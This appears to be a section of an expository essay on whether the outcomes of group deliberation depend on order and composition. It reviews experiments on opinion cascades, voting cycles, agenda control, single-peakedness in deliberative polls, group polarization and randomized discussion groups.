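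Early votes are common. AOM Insights' *The Best Way to Take Straw Polls before Group Decisions* cites a study in which two thirds of juries took an unofficial vote within the first half hour. Organisers of deliberative polls avoid the problem by discouraging even a show of hands, but a citizens' assembly has to vote at some point. A simultaneous written ballot would remove the effect of voting order, but not of who argued first.

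### Parallel worlds

A jury of six is too small to show how much an early lead can affect the outcome. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an online experiment, known as Music Lab, that divided more than 14,000 people among separate "worlds", each offering the same unfamiliar songs. In most worlds, people could see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Some songs became hits in one world but were among the least popular in another.

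*Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) applied the same design to political opinion in two experiments, with a total of 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans. In the first, 2,271 people said whether they agreed with 20 statements on subjects such as robot lawyers, licensed jurors and a ban on cryptocurrencies. The researchers chose issues on which people had little existing opinion and the parties had little existing disagreement. In eight of the ten worlds, each participant saw which party's supporters had so far been more likely to agree with the statement. In the other two, they saw nothing about earlier answers.

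The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' rates of agreement averaged about 10 percentage points where people couldn't see how the parties leaned, and between 21 and 29 points where they could, depending on how strongly people identified with their party. On 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. Across pairs of worlds, the parties had swapped sides 49 per cent of the time, about as often as would be expected by chance.

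The first ten people to answer largely set the direction. The gap between the parties among those ten correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who answered later. The gap in the worlds without influence, which reflects how much each statement appealed to each party on its own, correlated at only 0.18 with the gap in the worlds with influence.

The first ten people to answer can easily be unrepresentative. Suppose 55 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans would agree with a statement if left to themselves, and the first ten people are five from each party, all answering independently. More Democrats than Republicans will agree about half the time, and some of the remaining cases will be ties. About a quarter of the time, more Republicans will agree, and everyone who answers later will see the wrong party in the lead.

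The researchers deliberately made the influence strong. They printed each statement in the colour of the party that was ahead, and asked people for their opinion "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican". Participants had no briefing and no chance to discuss the statements. The results show how much a lead can influence people who know little about an issue and have just learned where their party stands on it. Participants in a deliberative poll have usually read the arguments, and no one tells them how the parties are leaning.

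### When an early lead wears off

Arnout van de Rijt (2019) argues in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* that most leads an option gains by chance disappear if enough people go on choosing. Suppose people choose between A and B one after another, and each can see the share x of earlier people who chose A. Let f(x) be the probability that the next person chooses A. A chance lead for A can last only if it reaches a level at which f(x) is at least as large as x. Otherwise, new people choose A less often than earlier people did, and the lead shrinks.

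In his example, only 15 per cent of people would choose A if they knew nothing about anyone else's choice, but by chance 95 per cent of the first group choose it. If people in the next group go halfway between their own preferences and the crowd's, 55 per cent of them choose A. If the two groups are the same size, 75 per cent of people so far have chosen A. Fewer than half of the next group then choose it, and B eventually becomes the majority choice.

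Halfway is not a special case. Let q be the share who would choose A unaided, and suppose people give the crowd any fixed weight w below 1, so that

f(x) = w × x + (1 − w) × q.

The only share that can sustain itself is then q, wherever the process starts. Stronger influence slows the return to q without preventing it.

Van de Rijt reanalysed six earlier experiments, including some famous demonstrations of social influence, and found that the better option was gaining ground in all of them. In Solomon Asch's studies of the 1950s, people judged which of three lines matched a fourth after hearing several confederates of the experimenter give the same wrong answer. They repeated the wrong answer 37 per cent of the time, but only 9 per cent of the time when one other person answered correctly, so the error could not have persisted in a longer sequence of people. In Music Lab, the songs' popularity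 was still moving back into line with their quality when the trials ended. Van de Rijt also ran a new experiment with longer sequences of choices, and the better option came to dominate in every trial.

He uses "better" to mean only the option that at least half of people would choose without knowing what others had chosen. A process that corrects itself in this sense returns to the opinion people began with, whether or not that opinion was good. This is what path independence requires, but most people hope for more from deliberation.

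Macy and colleagues looked for the same correction in their own data by comparing the first, middle and last thirds of participants, but the worlds were not converging. This is probably because they told people which party was ahead but not by how much. A lead of one person then has the same effect as a lead of a hundred, so f(x) jumps at the halfway point instead of rising steadily. Suppose 45 per cent of people would choose A unaided, and seeing a majority for either option moves 10 per cent of all people toward it. If A gets ahead, 55 per cent choose it and it stays ahead, but if B gets ahead, only 35 per cent choose A and B stays ahead.

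*The marginal majority effect* (2024) reports that such jumps also occur when the design does not emphasise who is ahead. Across several sets of choices, some about facts and some about taste, a bare majority could substantially change what people chose. The early leader could stay ahead for good if this effect was larger than the effect of the difference in quality between two options, but the better option recovered if it was smaller. This fits both sets of findings and suggests that accidents matter most when the options are nearly equal in appeal.

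Even if an early lead would eventually wear off, a small group may stop before it does. Suppose 40 per cent of people would choose A unaided, the first four people all choose it, and each later person's probability of choosing A is halfway between 40 per cent and A's share of the choices so far. On average, A will still have 74 per cent of the choices after thirteen people have spoken, and will not drop below half until about 150 have. Members of a real group can speak again and change their minds, which should make the lead fade faster. But van de Rijt's argument depends on nobody penalising dissent and on unpopular options staying available, and a committee in a hurry may not meet either condition.

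People who occasionally ignore the crowd can also make the result less dependent on accidents. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, start from Mark Granovetter's model, in which each of 100 people joins a riot once a certain number of others, their threshold, have joined. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each, so each person who joins triggers the next and all 100 riot. But if someone with a threshold of two replaces the person with a threshold of one, only one person riots. When Macy and Evtushenko let people occasionally act against their thresholds, most of this sensitivity to a single threshold disappeared. In a meeting, someone acting this way might raise an objection without waiting to see whether anyone else shares it.

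### Large groups and small ones

Larger groups may also depend less on who starts. In *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021) asked people to invent names for a continuous series of ambiguous shapes. In each round, the computer paired people at random and showed both partners the same three shapes. One partner typed a short label for one of the shapes, and both earned money if the other picked that shape. They ran the game with 80 pairs who played only with each other, and with 15 groups at each of four larger sizes (6, 8, 24 and 50 people).

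Separate pairs shared only 6 per cent of their labels on average, while separate groups of 50 shared half. The researchers attribute the difference to how often people thought of each label independently. Many people thought of "crab" or "bunny", but most labels occurred to only a few. A pair could easily settle on a rare label and then had no reason to drop it. In a group of 50, the common labels nearly always had enough independent supporters to spread. Giving the pairs more rounds only entrenched the differences between them.

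But a large group can also converge on whatever an organised minority wants. In six further trials with groups of 24, the researchers planted confederates, who made up 37 per cent of each group and deliberately used rare labels, such as "sumo" for shapes that people usually called "crab". Each group adopted the confederates' labels. Groups with confederates also shared 58 per cent of their labels with one another, compared with 35 per cent for groups without them. Agreement between separate groups can therefore reflect the same outside pressure on all of them.

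The players only needed to agree on a label, and no label was right or wrong. People discussing an airport care which option wins, so the experiment may be better evidence of how a group settles on words for a problem than of how it settles on a policy. Deliberative polls also split participants into small groups, with closer to ten people than fifty, so 226 participants hold many separate conversations instead of one.

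### Votes and reasons

In most of these experiments, people learned what others had chosen but not why. A laboratory game shows why that matters. One urn contains mostly red balls and another mostly blue, and the experimenter secretly picks one urn. Players take turns to draw a ball from it privately, put it back, and guess aloud which urn it came from. Each player hears the earlier guesses but doesn't see the balls that earlier players drew.

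Suppose two thirds of the balls in the red urn are red and two thirds of those in the blue urn are blue. The first two players draw red and guess the red urn. The third draws blue, but two reds and a blue still favour the red urn by two to one, so she guesses red as well. The fourth player knows that the third would have guessed red whatever she drew, so he learns nothing from her guess and is in the same position she was. Thirteen players could all guess red even if eleven of them drew blue. If two of the blue balls had come first, all thirteen would have guessed blue.

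The order matters in this game because players hear each other's guesses but don't see the balls behind them. If they announced their balls instead, everyone could count eleven blues and two reds, and the total would be the same in any order. But when van de Rijt reanalysed an experiment of this kind, he found that wrong majorities tended to shrink, because real players relied on their own ball more than the theory predicts.

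In a discussion, people can in principle share the evidence behind their opinions. The second experiment by Macy and colleagues suggests that even thinking about reasons weakens the influence of early answers. Before giving their own opinion, participants had to pick the most plausible explanation for their party's position and then predict, for a chance of winning $100, which party would be more likely to agree with the statement. The researchers expected these tasks to strengthen social influence. Instead, the correlation with the first ten answers fell from 0.67 to 0.42, and opinions in the groups without social influence became the better predictor, with a correlation of 0.69. The researchers think the tasks drew attention to the content of the statements and away from the parties' leanings.

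Real groups are often bad at sharing what they know. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, argue that discussion could correct for each member's partial information but often doesn't, because people mostly talk about what everyone already knew and what supports the opinion they already hold. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. All three members received the same half of the information, and the researchers divided the other half among them. The groups spent more time on the shared information, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much of the unshared information they discussed.

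An early vote might therefore do harm even if it changes nobody's mind. A juror who finds herself outnumbered five to one may decide that a detail only she noticed isn't worth mentioning. Winquist and Larson did not vary who spoke or voted first, so this is a guess about how the two findings combine. If every reason were heard, two groups that started with different speakers would at least weigh the same evidence, though some order effects would remain because people judge each argument in light of those they have already heard.

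## When can the order of decisions alone fix the outcome?

In most of the experiments described so far, order mattered because it changed what people thought. When a group decides by voting, order can matter even if no member changes their mind. This is most relevant to citizens' assemblies, which vote on their recommendations.

### Majorities that go in a circle

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that majority preferences can be circular even when nobody's own preferences are. Suppose three people have to decide whether to expand the local airport, keep it as it is or close it.

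- Ann prefers expanding to keeping, and keeping to closing.
- Ben prefers keeping to closing, and closing to expanding.
- Cal prefers closing to expanding, and expanding to keeping.

Ann and Cal prefer expanding to keeping, Ann and Ben prefer keeping to closing, and Ben and Cal prefer closing to expanding. Every option therefore loses to one of the others by two votes to one.

If the group votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option held back always wins. For example, expanding beats keeping and then loses to closing. A chair who knows the three rankings can get any of the three results by choosing which option to hold back.

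Members might see this coming. If the vote between expanding and keeping comes first, Ann can work out that expanding would then lose to closing, which she likes least. She does better to vote for keeping, which would beat closing. But the order still determines the outcome if all three people look ahead in this way. Keeping wins if closing is held back for the second vote, closing wins if expanding is held back, and expanding wins if keeping is held back.

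With more options, the order of votes can produce many more outcomes. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved this in *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models and Some Implications for Agenda Control* (1976) for options that vary along at least two dimensions, such as the number of flights and the size of a subsidy. He assumed that each voter has an ideal point, prefers options closer to it, and always votes for the option they prefer. If every option would lose a majority vote to some other option, then a sequence of majority votes leads from any option to any other, however unpopular. With two or more dimensions, an unbeatable option exists only if the voters' ideal points balance in an unusual way.

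Suppose three villages, each 10 km from the other two, are choosing a site for a clinic, and each wants it as close as possible. The proposed site is in the middle, 5.8 km from each village. Each village in a pair is as far from a site as from that site's mirror image across the line between the two villages. A point just short of the mirror image is therefore slightly closer to both, and both will vote to move the clinic there. If each pair does this once, the clinic ends up about 21, 15 and 12 km from the three villages. Every move passes by two votes to one, but the final site is farther from all three villages than the original one.

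### Steering a committee by its agenda

McKelvey's agenda setter needs to know everyone's preferences and be free to call as many votes as necessary. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), by Charles Plott and Michael Levine, grew out of a more ordinary situation, in which a large flying club they belonged to was about to choose its aircraft fleet by majority vote in a single meeting. Earlier meetings had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about those that remained. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda.

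They then ran experiments in which they tried to steer committees by the agenda alone. They concluded that, within some range of circumstances, controlling the agenda appears to be enough to control the decision, though they didn't know how wide that range was. Members could hardly talk to one another in these experiments, and several theories implied that the agenda would matter less if they could talk more. Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978), in *Communication and Agenda Influence*, therefore tried a design meant to encourage discussion, and found that the agenda was still the predominant factor in the outcome.

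An agenda can also decide the outcome when there is no cycle, if it eliminates several options at once. Suppose two members of a five-member assembly want to expand the airport, two want to close it, and all four rank keeping it as it is second. The fifth wants to keep it as it is, and would rather expand it than close it. Keeping it as it is would beat either alternative by three votes to two. But if the chair first asks whether anything should change, and everyone votes for the side that includes their favourite option, change wins by four to one, and expanding then beats closing by three to two. If the chair had first asked whether the airport should stay open, the assembly would have kept it as it is.

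The two members who want closure could prevent this by voting against change, if they foresee that expansion would win the next vote. In much of the theoretical literature, an agenda setter is therefore close to a dictator when everyone votes sincerely, but much weaker when everyone votes strategically. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that this literature considers only one type of agenda, and that legislatures and committees often use others. When all the common types are allowed, the agenda has more influence, even over strategic voters.

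Real committees are more stable than McKelvey's theorem might suggest. Fiorina and Plott ran experiments on committees whose members had relatively fixed preferences. When there was an option that no other could defeat in a majority vote, predicting that the committee would choose it was more accurate than rival theories. When there was no such option, the results were still more predictable than some theorists had expected. The theorem describes what a well-informed agenda setter could do, and most groups probably don't have one.

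### Decisions that bind later ones

Assemblies often vote on a series of connected propositions instead of a list of rival options. List (2004), *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, assumes that a group takes up such propositions one at a time and follows its majority on each, unless its earlier decisions already imply an answer, in which case it accepts that answer.

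Suppose the three members of a group agree that their town should expand its airport only if the expansion would create many jobs and the noise would be tolerable. One member accepts both claims, another accepts only the claim about jobs, and the third accepts only the claim about noise. A two-to-one majority therefore accepts each claim, but a two-to-one majority also denies that both are true. Each member is consistent, but the three majority opinions contradict one another, so the group has to overrule one of them, and the order of the votes determines which one.

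| Order of votes | What the group decides | Majority overruled |
|---|---|---|
| p, then q, then "p and q" | Accepts p and q, so must accept "p and q" | Against "p and q" |
| "p and q", then p, then q | Rejects "p and q", accepts p, so must reject q | For q |
| "p and q", then q, then p | Rejects "p and q", accepts q, so must reject p | For p |

In each case the group ends up with exactly the opinions of one of its members, and which member depends on the order of the decisions. Lawyers know this problem from courts with several judges, where a majority can accept each condition for liability while a different majority finds the defendant not liable.

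The order of decisions can even lead a group to overrule an opinion that all its members share. In another of List's examples, three members of a government each want to raise spending on two of education, health and defence, but not the same two. They all agree that raising all three would require higher taxes, which none of them wants. If they vote on taxes first, they rule out an increase, approve more money for education and health, and then have to refuse it for defence. If they vote on spending first, they approve all three increases and then have to raise taxes. With taxes first, the member who wants more for health and defence could gain by voting against health, which would leave room for defence. So the order may give people a reason to misstate their opinions even when everyone accepts it.

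List proves that two orders can lead to opposite decisions on a proposition if and only if the initial opinions about it are inconsistent, meaning that some imply the proposition and others imply its negation. Consistent opinions can still produce a milder kind of path dependence, in which the group accepts a proposition under one order and leaves it undecided under another. To rule this out, the group must also be disposed to accept everything its other opinions imply.

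The condition applies to individuals too. In one of List's examples, a person is inclined to believe that young people should be free to plan their own lives, and that compulsory national service would be unjustified because it would violate this freedom. He is also inclined to believe that national service reduces youth crime, and that reducing youth crime would justify it. He will reject national service if he starts with freedom and support it if he starts with crime. Gold and List (2004) use the same model in *Framing as Path Dependence* to explain why people choose differently when the same problem is described differently. An individual can at least notice the contradiction and work on it, but members of a group may have nothing to correct because each is already consistent.

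A group can avoid path dependence by changing its voting rule, but only if it gives something up. List shows that no rule can guarantee freedom from path dependence if it treats members equally, settles every question and allows members any consistent set of opinions. A group could act only on unanimous opinions, but it would often be deadlocked. It could instead require a majority large enough to prevent contradictory outcomes. With three propositions like those in the airport example, that majority must be more than two thirds, and none of the three majorities there would qualify.

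The remaining possibility is that members' opinions are structured enough to keep the majority consistent. For example, suppose the members can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents on the other. The majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every proposition, so it is as consistent as that person. If the third member of the airport group rejected both p and q, the three could line up this way, and the group would accept p but reject both q and "p and q", whatever the order.

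### Can discussion create a shared dimension?

Some political theorists hope that deliberation provides this kind of structure by making a group's rankings of the options single-peaked. Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be placed in a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that single-peaked rankings rule out majority cycles. With an odd number of people, the favourite of the person in the middle beats every other option.

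With three options and no ties, single-peakedness means that nobody ranks the middle option last. Ann, Ben and Cal's preferences fail this test whichever option is in the middle, because each option is somebody's last choice. If discussion convinced Cal that keeping the half-used airport is better than expanding it, nobody would rank keeping it last and the cycle would disappear, although all three would still have different favourites.

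Large groups almost never meet the condition exactly, so researchers measure how close they come. If n people rank the options, and m is the largest number whose rankings all fit the same line, then

S = m/n.

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, generated a million random sets of rankings of three options. For each set, S is the largest share of rankings that are single-peaked on the same left-to-right ordering of the options, which with three options means that none of those rankings puts the middle option last. The closer S was to 1, the more often there was a majority winner, meaning an option that beat or tied with each of the others in head-to-head majority votes.

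The New Haven deliberative poll randomly varied the order of two topics. S rose from 0.52 to 0.80 on sharing tax revenue and from 0.77 to 0.81 on the airport. The two topics' figures aren't directly comparable, because S normally can't fall below one third with four options, as on revenue sharing, or two thirds with three, as on the airport. On a scale where 0 is that minimum and 1 is a perfect fit, revenue sharing rose from 0.27 to 0.70 and the airport from 0.32 to 0.43.

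The rise in S on revenue sharing came mainly from the formal discussion. Farrar and colleagues report that in the half of the sample that discussed taxes first, S rose from 0.47 to 0.78 during the first session and then stayed about level. In the other half, it rose only from 0.56 to 0.63 during that session, and then to 0.84 once they had discussed taxes too. In each half, the majority winner changed from state incentives to voluntary sharing over the period when that half discussed taxes. The line for the whole sample stayed the same throughout, running from local control through voluntary sharing and state incentives to mandatory sharing. So the order of topics doesn't seem to have affected how people came to see this choice.

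List and colleagues looked at 13 issues from nine deliberative polls, including New Haven. S rose by 0.101 on average. It rose by an average of 0.134 on the ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention, but did not rise on average on the other three, which were the airport, the British monarchy and the proposal for an Australian republic. S rose more among people who knew more about the issue at the end than among those who knew less (0.147 against 0.052), which suggests that learning played a part. First choices became more concentrated on only four of the 13 issues, so participants were not simply coming to agree.

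This is fairly good evidence that deliberation organises people's preferences, at least on unfamiliar issues. The evidence that it prevents cycles is weaker. All 13 issues had a majority winner both before and after deliberation, so there was no cycle among the leading options for discussion to remove. Ingham (2013) thinks there is neither good theory nor solid evidence that deliberation prevents such voting paradoxes. In the computer simulations in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2021), deliberation tended to create irrational group preferences when participants were strongly biased toward their own opinions.

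Single-peaked rankings also do not protect a group from every agenda. The five assembly members who voted for change had single-peaked rankings, yet by voting that way they lost the option that would have beaten both others.

### Which dimension do people come to share?

Even when a shared dimension removes a cycle, the result may depend on which dimension people come to share. Suppose three people are choosing how to meet their region's electricity needs. One favours new fossil-fuel plants, another renewables and the third conservation. If the discussion is mainly about pollution, they might place conservation between fossil fuels and renewables, because it reduces the use of existing plants without replacing them. If it is mainly about how much to build, they might place renewables in the middle, between large new plants and none.

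Suppose that in each case they rank their second and third choices by distance along the line. Conservation then wins when the discussion is about pollution, and renewables win when it is about building. Nobody has changed their favourite, and there is no cycle on either line. The framing of the discussion determines the winner, as the order of votes did for Ann, Ben and Cal.

List and colleagues suggest that people build a dimension from whichever reasons become prominent in discussion, such as cost and cleanliness. Alternatively, people may adopt rankings they recognise as typical of the politicians they identify with. In either case, the briefing's emphasis or an early comment could influence the dimension.

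Their data include five deliberative polls for Texas electricity companies, each offering nearly the same four options: new fossil-fuel plants (F), renewables (R), conservation (C) and buying electricity from elsewhere (B). For each poll, the table shows the majority winner and the line that fitted the most people, as List and colleagues report them.

| Company | Line before | Line after | Winner before | Winner after |
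|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWEPCO | F–R–C–B | F–R–C–B | Renewables | Conservation |
| CPL | F–R–C–B | R–C–F–B | Renewables | Conservation |
| Entergy | F–R–C–B | F–C–R–B | Renewables | Conservation |
| HL&P | F–R–C–B | F–R–C–B | Renewables | Renewables |
| SPS | F–C–R–B | R–C–F–B | Conservation | Conservation |

Before deliberation, the same line fitted best in four of the five polls. Afterwards, three different lines fitted best across the five polls, although S had risen in every one. Deliberation seems to have made each group's preferences more orderly without leading the groups to see the choice in the same way. Still, conservation won in four of the five polls. Renewables won in the fifth, HL&P, but this doesn't show that the line determined the winner, because more than half of the participants there ranked renewables first, and renewables would have won on any line.

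These differences may not be path dependence. The companies served different parts of Texas, whose residents may have had different reasons to care about electricity. Even after deliberation, the best line fitted only 52 to 69 per cent of participants, so a few people could sometimes have determined which line fitted best. To test whether framing determines the dimension, researchers would need to draw groups at random from one population, give them the same options, and open the discussion with pollution in some groups and construction in others.

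## How much depends on who is in the group?

When the organisers of a deliberative poll form small groups by lot, a resident who is unsure about expanding the airport may spend the weekend mostly with supporters or mostly with critics. A group with more supporters will probably finish more favourable to expansion simply because its members started that way, whatever they say to one another. Path dependence concerns whether the unsure resident would have reached a different conclusion in a different group. Such a difference would be an effect of the group's composition, the mix of opinions and kinds of people in it at the start.

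### Group polarization

The best-known claim about group composition is that discussion makes a group more extreme. In *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a group's members "predictably move toward a more extreme point" on the side they already favoured. This effect is called group polarization, and Sunstein cites examples from research in over a dozen countries. In one example, moderately feminist American women became more strongly feminist after talking to one another.

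One explanation is that a group that leans one way knows more arguments for that side. Suppose five residents who lean toward expanding the airport each know two arguments for it and one against, all different, and each argument doubles the odds in favour of the side it supports. Alone, each resident puts the odds that expansion is a good idea at two to one. After they share their arguments, each knows ten for and five against, and the odds rise to 32 to one.

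Nobody in this group has reasoned badly. Each person leaned towards expansion for different reasons, so together they have more reason to favour it than any of them had alone. If all five had known the same three arguments, discussion should have left them at two to one in favour, and any shift would have come from counting an argument more than once. But five other residents, each with two arguments against expansion and one for it, would have reached 32 to one against. If both groups had read a briefing with all thirty arguments, they would have agreed.

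The other main explanation is social comparison. Someone who thinks of herself as keener on gun control than most people may join a group in which everyone is at least as keen. She may then shift her position to match the others or go further than them, even if she hears no new arguments. Sunstein adds that people grow more confident when they learn that others agree with them, and that confidence tends to make opinions more extreme. A complete briefing would do little to prevent either effect, but keeping members' opinions hidden from one another might help.

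In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie tested for polarization by having 63 Colorado citizens discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups. Some groups came from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and the others from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives became more conservative, so discussion widened the gap between participants from the two cities. However, the study had only about ten groups of six. And because each group came from one city, the results don't show what views the same people would have reached in mixed groups.

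The law in Sunstein's *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002) covers only groups that already lean one way. In a later book, quoted in Grönlund, Herne and Setälä's *Deliberation within and across Enclaves* (2013), he expects groups made up of equally opposed camps to move toward the middle, provided that members listen and don't hold rigidly to their positions.

### Mock juries

If discussion amplifies small differences between groups, it should make their decisions harder to predict. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000), in *Deliberating about Dollars*, found this in a study of mock juries awarding punitive damages. Individual jurors' awards were already erratic, and deliberation made awards more so. Averaging the independent figures of each jury's six members would have reduced the variation to about 40 per cent of that among individuals.

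The awards also rose. Sunstein reports that in 27 per cent of cases, the jury awarded at least as much as its most generous member had wanted before deliberating. Sunstein and colleagues think that arguments for a higher award are more persuasive. When jurors instead rated how severe the punishment should be, deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones, as group polarization would predict. But dollar awards have no upper limit, so they can vary much more from jury to jury than answers on a fixed scale, such as those given in a deliberative poll, can vary from group to group.

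### Averages across 21 deliberative polls

Luskin and colleagues looked for polarization in 21 deliberative polls with 372 small groups and 139 issues. They measured how each group's average opinion changed on each issue it discussed, which gave them 2,601 group-issue pairs. They scored opinions from 0 to 1 and counted a change as positive if the group moved further from the midpoint toward the side it already favoured, and as negative if it moved the other way. Groups polarized in 45.4 per cent of the pairs, and the average change was −0.022. A group of twenty would change slightly more than that if five members each moved 0.1 toward the other side.

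Opinions within groups converged in 59.5 per cent of the pairs, but again only slightly. Their standard deviation fell by 0.013 on average, even though individuals' opinions moved by an average of 0.203, a fifth of the scale.

Luskin and colleagues also checked whether groups moved toward the initial opinions of their more advantaged members, meaning men and people with above-median education or income. Groups did so slightly less than half the time on each measure. On average, the advantaged and the disadvantaged moved toward each other, and the advantaged moved a little further.

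These results are strong evidence that discussion doesn't generally make people more extreme. They don't contradict the Colorado experiment, because random groups usually include both sides and may have only a slight lean to amplify. Some of the movement toward the middle may be a measurement artefact. A group that scores just above the midpoint partly by chance will tend to score closer to it the next time, even if nobody has changed their mind. This effect is probably small, because the groups averaged about fifteen people, so much of the noise in individual answers would cancel out.

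The averages also can't show whether similar groups reached similar endpoints. Suppose two groups in the same poll start at 0.55, and one finishes at 0.75 and the other at 0.35. The first polarized by 0.2 and the second moderated by 0.2, so the average change is zero and polarization occurred half the time, even though the groups now favour opposite sides. If people within each group still disagree as much as before, the measure of convergence will also be zero.

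Such large splits must be uncommon, because Luskin and colleagues show that the changes cluster tightly around zero. But many groups could still have diverged by smaller amounts. Measuring the scatter among groups in the same poll would show whether they did, but Luskin and colleagues leave explaining the variation across groups and issues to later work.

### The same person in different company

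Cynthia Farrar and Donald Green, who both worked on the New Haven poll, ran a more direct test with three other researchers. J-PAL's *The Effect of Discussion Group Composition on Policy Preferences*, a summary by a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, describes three experiments in 2004 and 2005 with 3,128 Americans in 330 groups. Participants read a briefing, discussed the economy and national security in groups of 6 to 13, and questioned a balanced panel of experts, all in one day. The researchers then estimated an equation of the form

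final opinion = a + b × own initial opinion + c × average initial opinion of the others in the group,

with a separate value of a for each location. Because they assigned people to groups at random, c measures the effect of having companions with different opinions.

Companions' opinions affected people's own opinions on only 4 of 34 questions. If the researchers used the usual 5 per cent threshold and the questions were independent, chance would produce four or more such results about 9 per cent of the time. In the second and third experiments, the researchers also varied group size, whether members learned one another's opinions, and whether moderators were active or passive. None of these changes affected people's opinions.

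This result gives only limited support for a single endpoint, because random groups are too similar to provide a very demanding test. Suppose individual opinions have a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average opinion of nine companions then has a standard deviation of 0.1. Even if c were 0.3, someone whose companions' average opinion was one standard deviation more favourable than usual would finish only 0.03 higher. If final opinions scatter around the equation's predictions with a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of c is at least 0.09 for a single question in the first experiment, which had 721 participants. That experiment would probably have detected a c of 0.3 but would usually have missed one of 0.1.

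A larger event produced a different result. On 26 June 2010 the organisation AmericaSpeaks brought nearly 3,000 people together in 19 cities to discuss how to reduce the federal budget deficit. It seated them at random at 339 tables of about ten, each with a trained moderator and balanced reading material. In surveys, 2,793 participants rated six policies, such as raising taxes on the rich and cutting military spending. Researchers used a statistical model to separate real changes of opinion from random noise in the answers, and to divide the real changes into a general shift to the left or right and changes specific to one policy.

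The more conservative the others at a table were at the start, the more conservative a participant became, whether that participant was liberal, moderate or conservative. The researchers call the effect "substantively quite large", but it can't be converted into points on the questionnaire because their left–right scale has no natural unit. They report that the results held in a similar event on health policy in California in 2007.

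On specific policies, people at the same table tended to change their minds in the same direction, even after the researchers accounted for participants' initial opinions and the tables' general shifts to the left or right. Since the seating was random, something that happened at each table must have moved its members together. So τ, the first section's symbol for the extra spread between groups that discussion creates, was above zero. The cause might have been a good argument that only one table heard, a persuasive member or the moderator, and the data can't separate these.

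The researchers also conclude that there was no polarization, but they tested for something narrower than the definition used here. They asked whether conservatives became especially conservative as their companions became more conservative, and whether the same was true of liberals, and found no sign of either. Tables can polarize in the ordinary sense without anyone reacting disproportionately, if everyone at a right-leaning table moves a little to the right and everyone at a left-leaning table moves a little to the left. Whether this happened also depends on how far participants at every table moved toward the centre.

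Composition seemed to matter much more here than in the earlier experiments. One reason may be that those experiments tested one question at a time, so noise in people's answers could have hidden modest effects. The AmericaSpeaks study combined several questions and had more participants than any one of the three earlier experiments. Its participants also spent the whole day on one subject. Pooling the earlier data across questions would help show whether the two sets of results conflict. Until someone does that, the larger and less noisy study seems the better guide, and it suggests that the other people in a group influence the views a person ends up with.

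### Like-minded groups in Finland

Unlike these American events, one that Grönlund and colleagues ran in Finland in 2012 deliberately grouped people with others who agreed with them, while keeping most of the procedures of an ordinary deliberative event. They surveyed a random sample of adults in the Turku region about immigration and combined the answers to 14 questions into a score from 0 (against immigration) to 14 (in favour). They left out people near the middle and invited some of those who volunteered from each side. 207 people came, 86 opponents and 121 supporters.

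Within each camp, the researchers assigned people at random to like-minded or mixed groups. There were five groups of opponents, ten of supporters and eleven mixed groups with four people from each side. Everyone heard a short factual briefing, then discussed immigration for about four hours, including lunch. A trained moderator read out rules about respecting others and justifying one's opinions. A control group of 369 people answered surveys but didn't join a discussion.

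| Participants | Before | After | Change | Change minus control group's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents in like-minded groups | 5.05 | 5.73 | +0.67 | +0.17 |
| Opponents in mixed groups | 4.33 | 6.12 | +1.80 | +1.30 |
| Supporters in like-minded groups | 10.44 | 10.73 | +0.29 | +0.80 |
| Supporters in mixed groups | 9.95 | 9.90 | −0.06 | +0.45 |

The main finding of *Does enclave deliberation polarize opinions?* (2015) is that opponents of immigration became more tolerant even in like-minded groups. It concludes that deliberative norms can reduce the harm of discussion among people who agree.

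The control group makes this less convincing. Opponents who took part in no discussion also became more favourable, by 0.50 points, and supporters became less favourable, by 0.51. Grönlund and colleagues suggest that the surveys prompted people to think about immigration. But equal shifts toward the middle would also appear if nobody had changed their mind, because the researchers had chosen people with strong answers, and some of them had probably answered more strongly than usual that day. If the population average was about 7, a correlation of 0.83 between people's answers on the two occasions would produce the whole shift.

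In like-minded groups, opponents of immigration hardly moved compared with the control group. Supporters moved 0.80 points further in favour, which looks like polarization. That difference is more than three standard errors if participants are treated as independent, though they talked in only ten groups. Like-mindedness may not be the only cause, because all four sets of participants became more favourable than the control group. The briefing may have helped the case for immigration, or supporters may have had better arguments.

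The gap between supporters and opponents of immigration is unaffected by any shift that moves everyone equally. This gap shrank by 1.01 points among people who had no discussion, by 1.84 in mixed groups, and by only 0.39 in like-minded groups. So compared with no discussion, talking with the other side seems to have brought people closer together, while talking with allies seems to have kept them further apart. The difference between like-minded groups and no discussion is small enough that chance could explain it. Most of the extra narrowing in mixed groups came from opponents of immigration, since supporters in those groups barely changed.

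Three weeks later, opponents from like-minded and mixed groups had nearly the same average scores, 6.15 and 6.32 respectively. Those from mixed groups had still moved further, because they had started lower. Opponents from like-minded groups had kept moving toward tolerance after the event, which is hard to explain by anything said in their discussions, since the other members agreed with them.

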